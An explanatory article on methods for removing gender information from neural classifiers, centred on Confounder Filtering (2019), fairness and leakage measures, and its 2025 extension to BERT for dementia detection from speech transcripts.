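# Removing Gender Information from Neural Text Classifiers: Confounder Filtering (Wang et al., 2019) and Later Methods

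## What gender information in a text classifier is and how it is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of writing or transcribed speech, for example an occupation to a biography or a diagnosis to an interview. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from examples that people have labelled. Women and men differ somewhat, on average, in how they write and speak, and many labels are more common in one group than in the other. A network trained to predict the label can therefore learn to rely on a person's gender, even though gender is not part of the task.

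Researchers have tried several ways to remove gender information from text classifiers. Some methods switch off parts of the network, as in Confounder Filtering, which Haohan Wang, Zhenglin Wu and Eric Xing proposed in 2019. Others change the numbers the network uses to represent each text. Comparing these methods requires knowing where the gender information is and what would count as removing it.

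### Encoder, head and representation

In *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a classifier that takes the transcript of an elderly person describing a picture and returns the probability that the speaker has dementia. They started from BERT-base, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text.

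Such a network has two parts. The encoder, h, turns the transcript x into a list of numbers (768 in models of this size) called its representation. The head, c, turns the representation into a prediction, often with just a weighted sum, so the whole classifier is f(x) = c(h(x)). Both parts consist of weights, which are numbers that multiply the signals passing through the network. Training changes the weights in small steps that bring the predictions closer to the correct labels.

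Suppose most of the speakers with dementia in the training transcripts are women. Phrases that women use more often than men will then help to predict dementia, and training will strengthen the weights that respond to them. Gender is a protected attribute here, meaning a property of a person that the decision should not depend on.

### Why deleting "he" and "she" is not enough

The obvious remedy is to remove the gendered words before training. The best evidence on how well this works comes from a dataset that many later experiments also use. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The first sentence of each biography names the person's occupation, one of 28, which the classifier has to predict from the remaining sentences. The pronouns indicate each person's gender. The occupations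 range in size from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors, and most have far more people of one gender than the other.

De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names and eleven pronouns and titles, then trained new classifiers to predict gender from the remaining text. They used equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations, so random guessing would be right half the time. A simple model that used only which words occur reached 65.5% accuracy, and a recurrent neural network reached 68.2%.

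Larger pretrained models recover much more. In *TaCo*, a paper on erasing gender from finished representations, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to predict gender from the biographies. It was right 99% of the time on the original texts, and still right 90% of the time after they replaced every first name with "Sam" and substituted for the other explicit gender words. The 90% is not directly comparable with the 68.2%, because Jourdan and colleagues did not balance the occupations, and guessing from occupation alone is right 62% of the time on their data. It also measures the gender information in the text, and an encoder trained to predict occupations may keep less of that information.

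Some of the remaining signal comes from explicitly gendered words. The most predictive words in De-Arteaga and colleagues' gender classifier were "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". When they trained an occupation classifier without pronouns and names, it gave the word "women" more weight in every occupation than the classifier trained with them did. Deleting these words too would still leave many that correlate weakly with gender, and deleting all of those would leave little text. Dementia transcripts contain even less to delete, because speakers refer to themselves as "I".

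All of these experiments record gender as one of two values, based on indirect evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues took gender from pronouns. Sheng and colleagues used two dementia datasets, one of which has only the participants' reported biological sex. They inferred gender from it, which they call a strong assumption. An attacker's accuracy measures only how well it predicts these recorded values.

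### Leakage and guardedness

Researchers test whether a trained classifier has kept gender information by trying to predict gender from its internal representations of texts. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) set out the usual procedure in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They train the classifier on its task, freeze its encoder, and run texts through the encoder to collect their vector representations. They then train a separate classifier, the attacker, to predict a protected attribute such as gender from these vectors alone. Leakage is the attacker's accuracy on new examples minus the accuracy of guessing.

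In one of Elazar and Goldberg's tests, the task was to predict whether a tweet had mentioned another user. Half the authors in each class were women, so gender did not help predict the label. The attacker nevertheless predicted the author's gender with 60.1% accuracy, a leakage of 10.1 points above chance. A network trained from the start to predict gender reached 67.7%. When Elazar and Goldberg skewed the training data so that gender correlated with the label, the attacker's accuracy rose to 64.0%. Some tables report raw accuracy (60.1) and others report points above chance (10.1). Elazar and Goldberg use both in the same paper, so it helps to check which one a table contains.

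Measured leakage also depends on which vector the attacker gets. *Contrastive Learning for Fair Representations* (2021) separately reports leakage from the last hidden representation and from the classifier's output scores. The two can differ widely because the head may discard most of the information in the representation.

An attribute is called guarded if no attacker can predict it from the representation better than the best guess made without seeing the text. Nobody can test every possible attacker, so *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) defines guardedness against a chosen family of attackers, such as all linear ones, which can only add up the numbers in the representation with fixed weights. The attribute is guarded to within ε if the best attacker in that family gains less than ε over the best guess made without the text. The paper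 defines the gain in terms of information and also, more simply, in terms of accuracy. With equal numbers of women and men and ε = 0.02, the accuracy version requires every attacker in the family to stay below 52%.

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines linear guardedness in terms of a linear attacker's loss, the penalty that training minimises, and the definition covers every loss function of the usual convex type. For two groups, linear guardedness holds exactly when both have the same average representation (He, Li and colleagues, *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026). This can be a weak guarantee. Suppose the representation is a single number that is 0 for every man and either −1 or +1, equally often, for women. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression, a standard linear attacker, can do no better than output 50% for everyone. A small nonlinear network that checks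 whether the number is zero identifies everyone's gender correctly.

### Three different aims

Papers on removing gender often do not distinguish between three aims. The first is that gender should not be recoverable from the representation, and leakage measures how far a method falls short of this. The second is that predictions should not depend on gender. The third is that the classifier should make mistakes equally often for women and men.

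Dependence can be tested directly by changing only the gender cues. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, swapped the pronouns and titles in their test biographies, and found that between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predicted occupations changed, depending on the type of model. More often researchers compare rates between the groups. Imagine a dementia classifier tested on 100 women and 100 men, half of each with dementia:

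| Rate | Women | Men | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (share of healthy people it flags) | 15 of 50 = 0.30 | 5 of 50 = 0.10 | FPR gap = 0.20 |
| True positive rate (share of people with dementia it flags) | 40 of 50 = 0.80 | 35 of 50 = 0.70 | True-positive-rate gap = 0.10 |
| Positive rate (share of all people it flags) | 55 of 100 = 0.55 | 40 of 100 = 0.40 | Parity gap = 0.15 |

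A classifier satisfies demographic parity if its parity gap is zero, equal opportunity if its true-positive-rate gap is zero, and equalised odds if both its true-positive-rate and false-positive-rate gaps are zero. Sheng and colleagues compute the parity gap from the classifier's output probabilities rather than its yes-or-no predictions.

The usual measure on Bias in Bios is the true-positive-rate gap, calculated separately for each occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues' simplest classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have seen a smaller share of women than there was. These gaps are unstable when the groups are small. In the table above, one more false positive among the men moves the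 FPR gap by 0.02. Jourdan (2024), in *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, found that the standard fairness measures can give conflicting results on Bias in Bios, particularly with small training sets.

These gaps don't measure how well the classifier does its task, so the dementia studies measure that with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged people who have dementia, and recall is the share of people with dementia whom the classifier flags. The curve plots precision against recall as the threshold for flagging falls. If a classifier ranks five transcripts by estimated risk and the two from people with dementia come first and fourth, precision is 1 at the first of these and 2/4 at the second. The average, 0.75, is the usual estimate of the area. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the share of transcripts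 that come from people with dementia.

The three aims are related. If the representations of women and men had exactly the same distribution, every head would give both groups the same average output, and the parity gap would be zero. Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) make this point for medical images and add that equalised odds hold if the distributions match within each diagnosis, but they question whether either requirement is desirable. Elazar and Goldberg prove that a guarded classifier meets all the criteria above on data balanced for both label and attribute.

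Real methods guard against only a limited family of attackers, which weakens the implication. Ravfogel and colleagues show that it still holds for linear attackers if the classifier's head is also linear and has only two possible outputs. With equal numbers of women and men, guardedness to within ε in accuracy keeps the parity gap below 2ε. The guarantee fails with more outputs, so it can cover a yes-or-no dementia classifier but not a classifier with 28 occupations. They took biographies whose representations had been treated so that linear attackers failed, and searched for a linear classifier whose predicted classes would reveal gender. Four to eight classes were enough to recover gender almost completely. They built that classifier to reveal gender, and one trained on occupations may not behave the same way.

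Equal error rates across genders do not imply that a model ignores gender. Han and colleagues' method Gate, for example, deliberately gives the network demographic information and aims to equalize errors. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared Gate with a range of other methods on tweets and biographies and found no correlation between leakage and true-positive-rate gaps. Low leakage is therefore poor evidence of equal treatment, and a paper that reports only one of these measures does not establish the other.

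### Confounding shift

A confounder is a variable that affects both the text and the label. Gender is a confounder in the dementia example because it influences how people speak and because, as Sheng and colleagues note, the incidence of dementia differs between women and men. A classifier that uses gender as a shortcut may be more accurate as long as new patients resemble the training data. The shortcut becomes a problem when the link between gender and diagnosis changes, which is called confounding shift.

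Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Adjustment of Confounding by Provenance for Robust Text Classification*, devised a way to produce such shifts in any desired strength. They worked with clinical notes on drug abuse, where the confounder was the hospital that a note came from, and drew samples in which the ratio of the two hospitals' rates took a chosen value. For gender and dementia the ratio is

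α = P(dementia | female) / P(dementia | male).

Sheng and colleagues keep half the sample female and half with dementia, so the dementia rates among women and men must add up to 1. The rate is α/(1 + α) for women and 1/(1 + α) for men. With α = 3 in training, the rates are 0.75 and 0.25, and with α = 1/3 in the test set, they are swapped. A classifier that had learned only to answer "dementia" for every woman and "healthy" for every man would be right 75% of the time in training but 25% of the time in the test, compared with 50% for random guessing.

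Ding and colleagues statistically adjusted a model for the hospital and compared it with an ordinary model. With simple word-based representations, the adjusted model's AUPRC was 0.02 to 0.04 higher when the test data shifted far in one direction, and 0.01 to 0.02 lower when they shifted in the other.

The aims also conflict when the rates are unequal. Where α = 3, a perfect dementia classifier has an FPR gap of zero but a parity gap of 0.5, because 75% of the women and 25% of the men are ill. Reducing the parity gap to zero would introduce errors. Sheng and colleagues therefore compare false positive rates on their shifted test sets and measure the parity gap only on a test set with α = 1.

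Leakage has the same complication, since the diagnosis itself predicts gender. Someone who knows only the diagnosis can guess "woman" for the ill and "man" for the healthy and be right 75% of the time. He et al., who work with images, separate this unavoidable part from the extra information that a representation carries about people with the same label. They prove that a linear method cannot remove both. Suppose the average representation is a for everyone with dementia and b for everyone without it, regardless of gender. The overall average is then 0.75a + 0.25b for women and 0.25a + 0.75b for men. These are equal only if a = b, and in that case the averages no longer distinguish the ill from the healthy. Elazar and Goldberg keep the unavoidable part out of their leakage measure by training and testing their attackers on balanced data, where the label does not predict gender.

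## Confounder Filtering: the 2019 method and its medical tests

Diagnostic networks often have to work on patients unlike those in their training data. Wang, Wu and Xing (2019), in *Removing Confounding Factors Associated Weights in Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of Hodgkin lymphoma, where the ratio of male to female patients reverses towards adolescence. A network trained on young volunteers may learn the ratio for their age group and then produce too many false positives when doctors use it on the whole population. They proposed Confounder Filtering to prevent such errors.

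They also object to using gender when the ratio is stable, because gender-related features are not directly associated with having the disease. This argument is weaker because sex can be a real risk factor, as it is for dementia, and a model that ignores it may be less accurate.

Haohan Wang and Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University and Zhenglin Wu of the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign presented confounder filtering in January 2019 at the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing in Hawaii. (Tianlu Wang's 2019 paper on image models is about adversarial training, a different approach.) An earlier version from 2018, titled "Fair deep learning prediction for healthcare applications with confounder filtering", lists Wu as first author and also includes Mingze Cao and Yin Chen. *Deep Learning for Genomics* (2018), a review that cites this version, gives it the same preprint number as the symposium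 paper, so it is not a separate study of fairness. The symposium version does not compare error rates between women and men.

### Select-Additive Learning

Confounder Filtering grew out of a method for judging opinions in online videos. In *Select-Additive Learning* (2016), presented at a multimedia conference in 2017, Wang, Meghawat and colleagues trained networks to tell positive from negative statements by the speaker's words, voice and face. Their main dataset, MOSI, contains 2,199 utterances from 93 speakers. With so few speakers, a network can learn which ones tend to be negative. If everyone with glasses in the training videos dislikes the film, the network may treat glasses as a sign of a bad review. Speaker identity is the confounder, and a statistical test showed that sentiment in MOSI depended strongly on it.

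The procedure starts with a network that has already learned the task. In the selection phase, a small second network, r, receives only the speaker's identity, z, and learns to reproduce the representation h(x) as closely as it can. It can match only what the speaker's identity predicts, and a penalty on its weights keeps it from fitting more than it needs to. In the addition phase, the head learns the task again from a noisy version of the representation:

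h(x) + r(z) ⊗ ε

Here ε is a list of random numbers with mean zero, and ⊗ multiplies two lists element by element. The noise is strongest where r(z) is large, so the head learns to rely on other parts of the representation.

Wang, Meghawat and colleagues tested the result on people who were not in the training data. Accuracy from words alone rose from 67.8% to 73.2%. With words, voice and face together it rose from 71.5% to 73.0%, but with voice and face only it fell from 66.1% to 62.1%. Accuracy from words also rose on two other datasets, from 60.5% to 65.7% on YouTube reviews and from 52.2% to 56.9% on Spanish reviews in English translation.

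These are results on text, which the 2019 paper lacks, but the method did not remove information about the confounder, which here was the speaker's identity. Wang, Meghawat and colleagues measured how far apart the speakers' clusters of representations lay, relative to the spread within each cluster. For words, this ratio rose by 9%, so the speakers became slightly easier to tell apart. The same ratio for positive and negative statements rose by 44%, and the networks became better at the task.

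Confounder Filtering keeps the division into encoder and head but drops the second network and the noise. It retrains the head itself to find which weights respond to the confounder. The paper also contrasts this method with that of *Enlightening Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge of Confounding Factors* (Zhong and Ettinger, 2017), which trained an image network to predict an object's class and pose at the same time so that it could account for the pose. Wang, Wu and Xing instead train for the task first and the confounder second, which lets them see which weights change in the second round.

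### The algorithm

Let x be an input, y its task label and s its confounder label. For example, x could be a transcript, y a diagnosis and s a gender. The encoder h has weights θ, the head c has weights φ, and L is the loss. The method has five steps.

1. Train the whole network for the task. This gives the weights

   (θ̂, φ̂) = argmin over θ, φ of L(y, c(h(x; θ); φ)),

   where "argmin" means the values that make the loss smallest.

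2. Hold the encoder fixed at θ̂ and continue to train the head, now to predict the confounder:

   φ̃ = argmin over φ of L(s, c(h(x; θ̂); φ)).

3. Record how much each head weight φᵢ changes at each of the n training steps, ignoring the sign, and take the average:

   πᵢ = (1/n) Σₜ |Δφᵢ,ₜ|.

4. Build a weight mask that is 0 where the average change exceeds a threshold τ and 1 elsewhere:

   Mᵢ = 0 if πᵢ > τ, and Mᵢ = 1 otherwise.

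5. Multiply the mask into the head weights from step 1:

   φ̂′ = φ̂ ⊗ M.

The final classifier is c(h(x; θ̂); φ̂′). It uses the weights from step 1, and the retraining in step 2 only determines which of them to set to zero. Wang, Wu and Xing set τ so that the mask removes the top 20% to 25% of the weights, which would be about 154 to 192 weights in a head with 768.

The printed formulas contain some slips that affect implementation. The second objective uses the task label y instead of the confounder label s, so as printed it would train the head on the original task again. The intended label is clear from the surrounding text, and Sheng and colleagues use the confounder label when they restate the method.

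Wang, Wu and Xing also call πᵢ the "frequency" of updates, although their formula averages the size of the changes. Frequency and average size can rank weights differently. Suppose that over 100 steps, one weight changes by 0.001 at every step and another changes by 0.5 at each of only ten steps. The first changes more often, but its average change is 0.001, compared with 0.05 for the second. The method would therefore remove the second weight first.

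Wang et al. mention a random alternative to the threshold, in which Mᵢ is 1 with probability πᵢ. This would do the opposite of what they want, because the weights that changed most would be the most likely to be kept. A probability of 1 − πᵢ would work if πᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Their experiments use the threshold.

The paper is less clear about which weights the method tracks. The overview describes replacing the top layer with a new classifier for the confounder, while the formulas describe retraining the head's existing weights. The same output layer can serve for dementia and gender because each has two values. But one experiment has a yes-or-no task and ten students as the confounder, which require output layers of different shapes, so the weights to compare would have to lie below the output layer. Sheng and colleagues interpret the original method as training only the classification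 head in the second phase.

### A worked example

Suppose a small dementia classifier represents each transcript by five numbers, and its head computes their weighted sum using the weights below. A higher score means dementia is more likely. The third column shows how much each weight changes, on average, as the head learns to predict gender.

| Position | Head weight | Average change | Weight after masking | Transcript's representation |
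|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0.31 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Before masking, the score is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 1.05. Removing the top fifth of the weights removes only the second, which has the largest average change. The score becomes 1.2 + 0 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.45 = 1.85. With the usual conversion from scores to probabilities, the estimated probability of dementia rises from 74% to 86%.

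A second transcript differs only in having 0 at position 2. Its score is 1.85 both before and after masking. The two speakers' scores used to differ because of a number that mostly reflects gender, and now they are the same.

The fifth weight changed by 0.12, more than any of the three that barely changed, but it stays because the mask removes only one weight. If the fifth number also differs between women and men, the classifier will still use that difference. Removing a larger share of the weights would remove this one too, but it may be useful for the diagnosis. The method doesn't retrain the remaining weights after the removal. In this example, everyone with a positive number at position 2 now gets a higher score, so a threshold for flagging patients that worked well with the old scores may flag too many people.

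A large average change is also an imperfect sign that a weight carries gender information. If a head like this one learns from one example at a time, each step usually changes weight i by

η (s − p) zᵢ,

where η sets the step size, p is the predicted probability that s = 1, and zᵢ is the number that the weight multiplies. Imagine that one such number is 5 for every speaker, while another is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. The first contains no information about gender and the second identifies it perfectly. The first weight nevertheless moves five times as far at every step, so the mask would remove it first. Training on larger batches reduces the problem, because for the constant number the pushes from women and men largely cancel out before the weight moves.

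### Task and confounder labels from different datasets

No step needs both labels for the same input, because step 1 uses only task labels and steps 2 and 3 use only confounder labels. A hospital with dementia transcripts but no record of the speakers' gender could therefore find the mask using other transcripts that do record gender. Select-Additive Learning does not allow this, since its addition phase needs the speaker's identity and the sentiment of the same utterance.

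A second dataset can also make the mask more precise. If dementia is more common among the women in the training data, signs of dementia help to predict gender, so retraining will change the weights that detect them, and the mask may remove those weights. If women and men in the second dataset are equally likely to have dementia, or everyone in it is healthy, these signs don't help to predict gender, so retraining is less likely to change those weights.

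However, for this to work, the encoder has to represent the confounder in much the same way in both datasets. The words that distinguish women's language from men's may be different in picture descriptions and film reviews. A mask from film reviews could then fail to remove the weights that respond to gender in the picture descriptions.

### The four medical experiments

Wang, Wu and Xing added Confounder Filtering to existing networks for four tasks. They also released code with a simpler demonstration, in which they add artificial patterns to a standard set of small photographs as a confounder.

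| Task | Confounder | Network | Accuracy without and with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect lung cancer in CT scans | Contrast material | Five image networks | Improved across the networks |
| Outline the heart's right ventricle | Patient's identity | U-net | 0.9477 → 0.9565 |
| Tell from brain waves whether a student is confused | Student's identity | Bidirectional LSTM | 73.3% → 75.0% |
| Detect brain tumours in scans | Gender | Five image networks | Improved for most, worse for VGG19 |

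For the lung experiment, they combined 1,310 images from 25 healthy people with scans of 69 patients who had adenocarcinoma, a common type of lung cancer. The patients' scans used contrast material, which makes some tissues stand out, so a network could learn to detect the contrast material instead of the cancer. To find the weights that respond to it, they used 475 series of scans from the same 69 patients, half with contrast and half without. Since all of these patients had cancer, the network could not confuse contrast with the diagnosis during retraining.

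They compared five image networks, AlexNet, CifarNet, LeNet, VGG16 and VGG19, and show the accuracies in a chart. They trained on 1,290 images from 20 of the healthy people and 1,214 images from 61 of the patients. That leaves a small test set, with scans of eight patients and only 20 images from five healthy people, so each healthy image is 5% of the healthy test images. The contrast dataset also covers all 69 patients, so the eight test patients helped to determine the mask unless they left those patients out.

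Besides contrast, the scans from the two sources differed in slice thickness, which was 1.25 mm for the healthy scans and 3 to 6 mm for the patients' scans. A network could tell the groups apart by this difference alone, and the researchers did not filter it out.

The heart experiment used 243 images from 16 patients, on which physicians had marked the right ventricle. The researchers rotated, stretched and made other changes to the images to get more training examples. U-net, a network that labels each pixel by the structure it belongs to, reached an accuracy of 0.9477 on its own and 0.9565 after filtering for the patient's identity, which reduced the error by about a sixth, from 5.2% to 4.4%. The paper does not report how much these figures vary between training runs, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

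In the third experiment, ten college students watched ten video clips from online courses, five of which were confusing, while a headset recorded their brain waves (EEG). The baseline was a bidirectional LSTM, which processes a signal both forwards and backwards in time. Its accuracy was 73.3%, compared with 67.2% for a support vector machine, a simpler type of classifier. Filtering out the student's identity raised the LSTM's accuracy to 75.0%.

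Wang, Wu and Xing describe the confounder in this experiment as the students' demographic information in the introduction, but as the students' identities in the description of the data. The gain of 1.7 percentage points is too small to be good evidence. Ten students and ten clips make 100 recordings. If each recording counts as one example, the gain amounts to fewer than two recordings, and the standard error of an accuracy near 75% is about four points. They also took the 73.3% from an earlier publication, so the two models may have been trained and tested on different splits of the data.

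The brain tumour experiment is the only one of the four with gender as the confounder. The healthy scans came from 100 people, 20 from each of five decades of age, with equal numbers of women and men in each group. The tumour scans came from 120 patients. The researchers used the same five networks as in the lung experiment. Filtering improved accuracy in most cases but reduced it for VGG19, the deepest of the five. In their conclusion, the researchers nevertheless call the improvement consistent across all the experiments.

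The healthy scans were magnetic resonance angiograms, which show blood vessels, and the tumour scans were CT scans, which use X-rays. A network could separate the two groups perfectly by recognising the type of scan. Wang, Wu and Xing acknowledge this and warn that high accuracy may not carry over to practical use. They maintain that the experiment can still show whether the same network is more accurate with filtering than without it.

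A relative improvement does not show that gender was the reason. Gender confounds the comparison only if it differs between the healthy people and the patients, and the paper does not give the proportion of women among the patients. Age could also be a confounder. *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications* explains that a network can learn signs of age instead of disease if the patients are much older than the healthy participants. A common precaution is to match the groups when collecting the data, but this is difficult when they come from separate archives.

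### Accuracy as the only measure

All four experiments measure success by accuracy, which is a poor test of whether a confounder has been removed. In the lung data, contrast material is correlated with cancer in both the training and test sets, so removing this confounder should, if anything, lower accuracy. Higher accuracy after filtering therefore needs another explanation.

Perhaps the original networks had fitted their small training sets too closely, and switching off a fifth of the head's weights made them less sensitive to accidental details. Wang, Wu and Xing could have checked this by zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen weights, but they report no such comparison. A test set with the opposite link between confounder and label, such as healthy people with contrast material and patients without it, would have been even more informative. Their stated aim was better accuracy across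 groups of patients, but in the lung and brain experiments the training and test images came from the same collections.

For the lung and brain tasks, Wang et al. plotted eight weights of the top layer over 80 passes through the training data and found that the weights that changed often differed between the two phases. They concluded that the task and the confounder depend on different weights. Eight weights are a small sample, and the plots don't show how many weights serve both purposes. A weight may also change little in the second phase because its value from the first phase already suits both tasks.

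Wang et al. then used a method that selects the most relevant pixels to look for the parts of the images related to the confounders. The selected pixels formed no clear pattern. The researchers take this as evidence that the confounders would be hard to remove from the images beforehand, which would make a method that works inside the network more valuable. But the selected pixels would also form no clear pattern if the selection method had failed to find the confounders.

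None of the experiments involved text, and the researchers never trained an attacker to predict the confounder after filtering. An attacker with access to the representation would have done exactly as well as before, because filtering does not change the encoder. It would have been more useful to test whether the masked head's scores still differed between women and men with the same diagnosis. The healthy brain scans would have suited this test well because they included equal numbers of women and men at every age.

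## The 2025 extension to transformers, tested on dementia transcripts

Confounder Filtering masks only weights near the end of a network. Sheng and colleagues, from the universities of Minnesota and Washington, suspected that this would miss much of the gender information in a language model like BERT, because training on a new task changes weights at every depth. At the Association for Computational Linguistics' annual meeting in Vienna in July 2025, they presented two methods that also mask weights inside the encoder, the Extended Confounding Filter and the Dual Filter.

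BERT-base is a transformer, a type of network that processes all the words of a text together. It first replaces each word, or piece of a longer word, with a vector of 768 numbers from an embedding table of about 30,500 entries. Twelve layers then update these vectors. Each layer has an attention block, which mixes information from the other words into each word's vector, and a feed-forward block, which transforms each vector separately.

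The attention block contains four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine how much each word draws on every other word, the value matrix determines what it takes from them, and the output matrix combines the results. The feed-forward block has two larger matrices. Together with the embedding table, these matrices contain about 108 million weights. The head has only 768 weights for each of its two outputs.

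### The Extended Confounding Filter

The Extended Confounding Filter begins by training the whole network to predict dementia and saving the resulting weights. It then trains the network to predict gender, several times over. Each round starts from the saved weights and leaves more of the network free to change:

1. In the first round, only the head can change, as in the 2019 method.
2. In the next round, the head and layer 12, the layer closest to it, can change.
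3. Each further round frees one more layer, down to layer 1.
4. In the last round, the embedding table can change as well.

This makes 14 rounds of gender training. After each batch of examples, the method records how far each weight moved and normalises the changes within each matrix. At the end of the round, it averages these changes, finds the 15% of weights in each unfrozen matrix that changed most, and sets those weights to zero in the saved dementia classifier. This zeroes about 230 weights in the first round and about 16 million in the last.

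The size of a weight's inputs can distort this ranking, but less so here because Sheng and colleagues used AdamW, a training algorithm that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. The recorded changes therefore depend mostly on how consistently the examples push a weight in one direction, which is a better sign that the weight responds to gender.

### The Dual Filter

The Extended Confounding Filter removes the same share of weights from every matrix it filters, although some matrices may be much more related to gender than others. It also doesn't account for whether the removed weights matter for classifying dementia. The Dual Filter addresses both problems by ranking the weights of the whole encoder together and comparing two rankings.

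It starts with two copies of the same pretrained model and trains one to predict dementia and the other to predict gender. It records the average change of every weight in both copies, except in the heads, which have different tasks and which the researchers expected to change most. Let D be the k% of weights that changed most in the dementia copy, and G the k% that changed most in the gender copy. There are three possible masks:

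- the intersection mask, D ∩ G, which removes the weights on both lists;
- the difference mask, G \ D, which removes the weights that are only on the gender list;
- the union mask, which combines these two and so removes everything on the gender list.

The method applies the chosen mask to the dementia copy and discards the gender copy. For example, if an encoder has ten weights and k is 40%, each list contains four weights.

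| Weight | Average change, dementia copy | Average change, gender copy | On which list | Removed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | Both | Intersection, union |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | Gender | Difference, union |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Dementia | None |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Neither | None |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Both | Intersection, union |
| 6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | Gender | Difference, union |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.3 | Neither | None |
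| 8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Dementia | None |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Neither | None |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Neither | None |

The intersection mask removes weights 1 and 5, the difference mask removes 2 and 6, and the union mask removes all four. The difference mask looks safest for the diagnosis because it keeps every weight that changed much during dementia training. The intersection mask removes weights that the dementia classifier may use to detect gender, at the risk of also removing signs of dementia.

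A larger k does not always mean a larger difference mask. With k at 100%, every weight would be on both lists and the difference mask would be empty. In the experiments it was largest at a k of about 40%. (The description of the experiments gives the third mask as the intersection of the other two, which would always be empty. The formal algorithm has the union.)

The gender copy starts from the pretrained model, so the Dual Filter can find gender-related weights that the other methods may miss because dementia training has already set them to suitable values. The Dual Filter also takes less compute, since it trains two models, while the Extended Confounding Filter needs one round of dementia training and 14 rounds of gender training.

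Both methods set the selected weights to zero, which is a drastic change in a pretrained model because fine-tuning usually moves each of BERT's weights by only a small fraction of its size. Zeroing a weight removes its contribution to the model's general knowledge of English along with whatever the dementia training added. Sheng and colleagues want to remove bias that the model learned during fine-tuning, so resetting the selected weights to their pretrained values would have been a natural alternative, but they don't report trying it.

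*SWiFT* (2025), which presents a related method for reducing bias, reports that replacing all-or-nothing masks with graded ones improves fairness and accuracy. However, its masks control how much each weight changes during fine-tuning and do not switch weights off.

### The dementia transcripts

The main dataset was the Pittsburgh corpus of DementiaBank, in which elderly people describe the "Cookie Theft" picture from a standard test of language disorders. It has 548 transcripts from 290 people, some of whom took the test several times. Sheng and colleagues used only each person's last transcript, so that the text would match the diagnosis. The other dataset was the Carolinas Conversation Collection, which contains interviews about people's lives and health. Sheng and colleagues used the 394 interviews, from 70 people, for which the speaker's gender was available.

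| Dataset | Healthy women | Women with dementia | Healthy men | Men with dementia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DementiaBank (people) | 57 | 126 | 41 | 66 |
| Carolinas (interviews) | 220 | 103 | 42 | 29 |

Gender and dementia are only weakly linked in these data. In DementiaBank, 69% of the women and 62% of the men have dementia, so α, the ratio of the two rates, is 1.12. In the Carolinas interviews the rates are 32% and 41%, and α is 0.78.

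For the main experiments, the researchers resampled the transcripts to make the link between gender and dementia much stronger. They trained models at α values of 0.2, 0.33, 1, 3 and 5, and tested each at the reciprocal value, 1/α. When α is 0.2 in training, one in six women and five in six men have dementia, and the test set swaps these rates. The researchers call the choice of the reciprocal arbitrary. Using it makes the experiment a stress test, with a far greater shift than a clinic is likely to see.

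Each configuration had 480 training examples, 120 validation examples and 150 test examples. The model read at most 256 word pieces of each transcript and trained for up to 20 passes through the data. The researchers kept the version with the highest AUPRC on the validation set. Because the validation set had the same α as the training set, this rule favours versions that use gender as a shortcut, and it may have made the unmasked models depend on gender more than necessary.

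Gender training used only transcripts from healthy people, which makes the mask less likely to remove weights that detect dementia.

### Differences between women and men before masking

Before masking anything, Sheng and colleagues checked whether BERT-base worked equally well for both genders. They trained it on the full datasets, using five-fold cross-validation with three repeats, and computed AUPRC separately for women and men. They then repeated this with data balanced by discarding transcripts from the larger groups.

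| Dataset | AUPRC difference, original data | AUPRC difference, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| DementiaBank | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| Carolinas | 0.152 | 0.102 |

All four differences were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.007 or less. But the repeated runs share most of their training data, so they are not independent, and the p-values probably overstate the certainty.

The results show that the classifier works better for one gender. This is not enough to establish the researchers' conclusion that gender confounds dementia detection regardless of how many women and men are in the data. On the original data, part of the difference could come from the measure. Random guessing in DementiaBank would give an AUPRC of about 0.69 for women and 0.62 for men, because a larger share of the women have dementia. This gap of 0.07 is larger than the observed gap of 0.055. Balancing the data removes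 this explanation, but dementia may still be easier to recognise in one gender than in the other.

An independent study, *Bias and Fairness in Self-Supervised Acoustic Representations for Cognitive Impairment Detection* (Gulzar, Riedhammer and colleagues, 2026), found a similar problem in voice recordings of 229 people from the same Pittsburgh corpus. Its classifier correctly recognised 86% of the healthy men but only 68% of the healthy women, an FPR gap of 0.18. The gap was still 0.13 after the researchers balanced the data by diagnosis and gender.

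The classifier also ranked the women less accurately than the men, so using a different threshold for each gender would not have solved the whole problem. Gulzar and colleagues suspect that the speech model they used was biased by its pretraining data.

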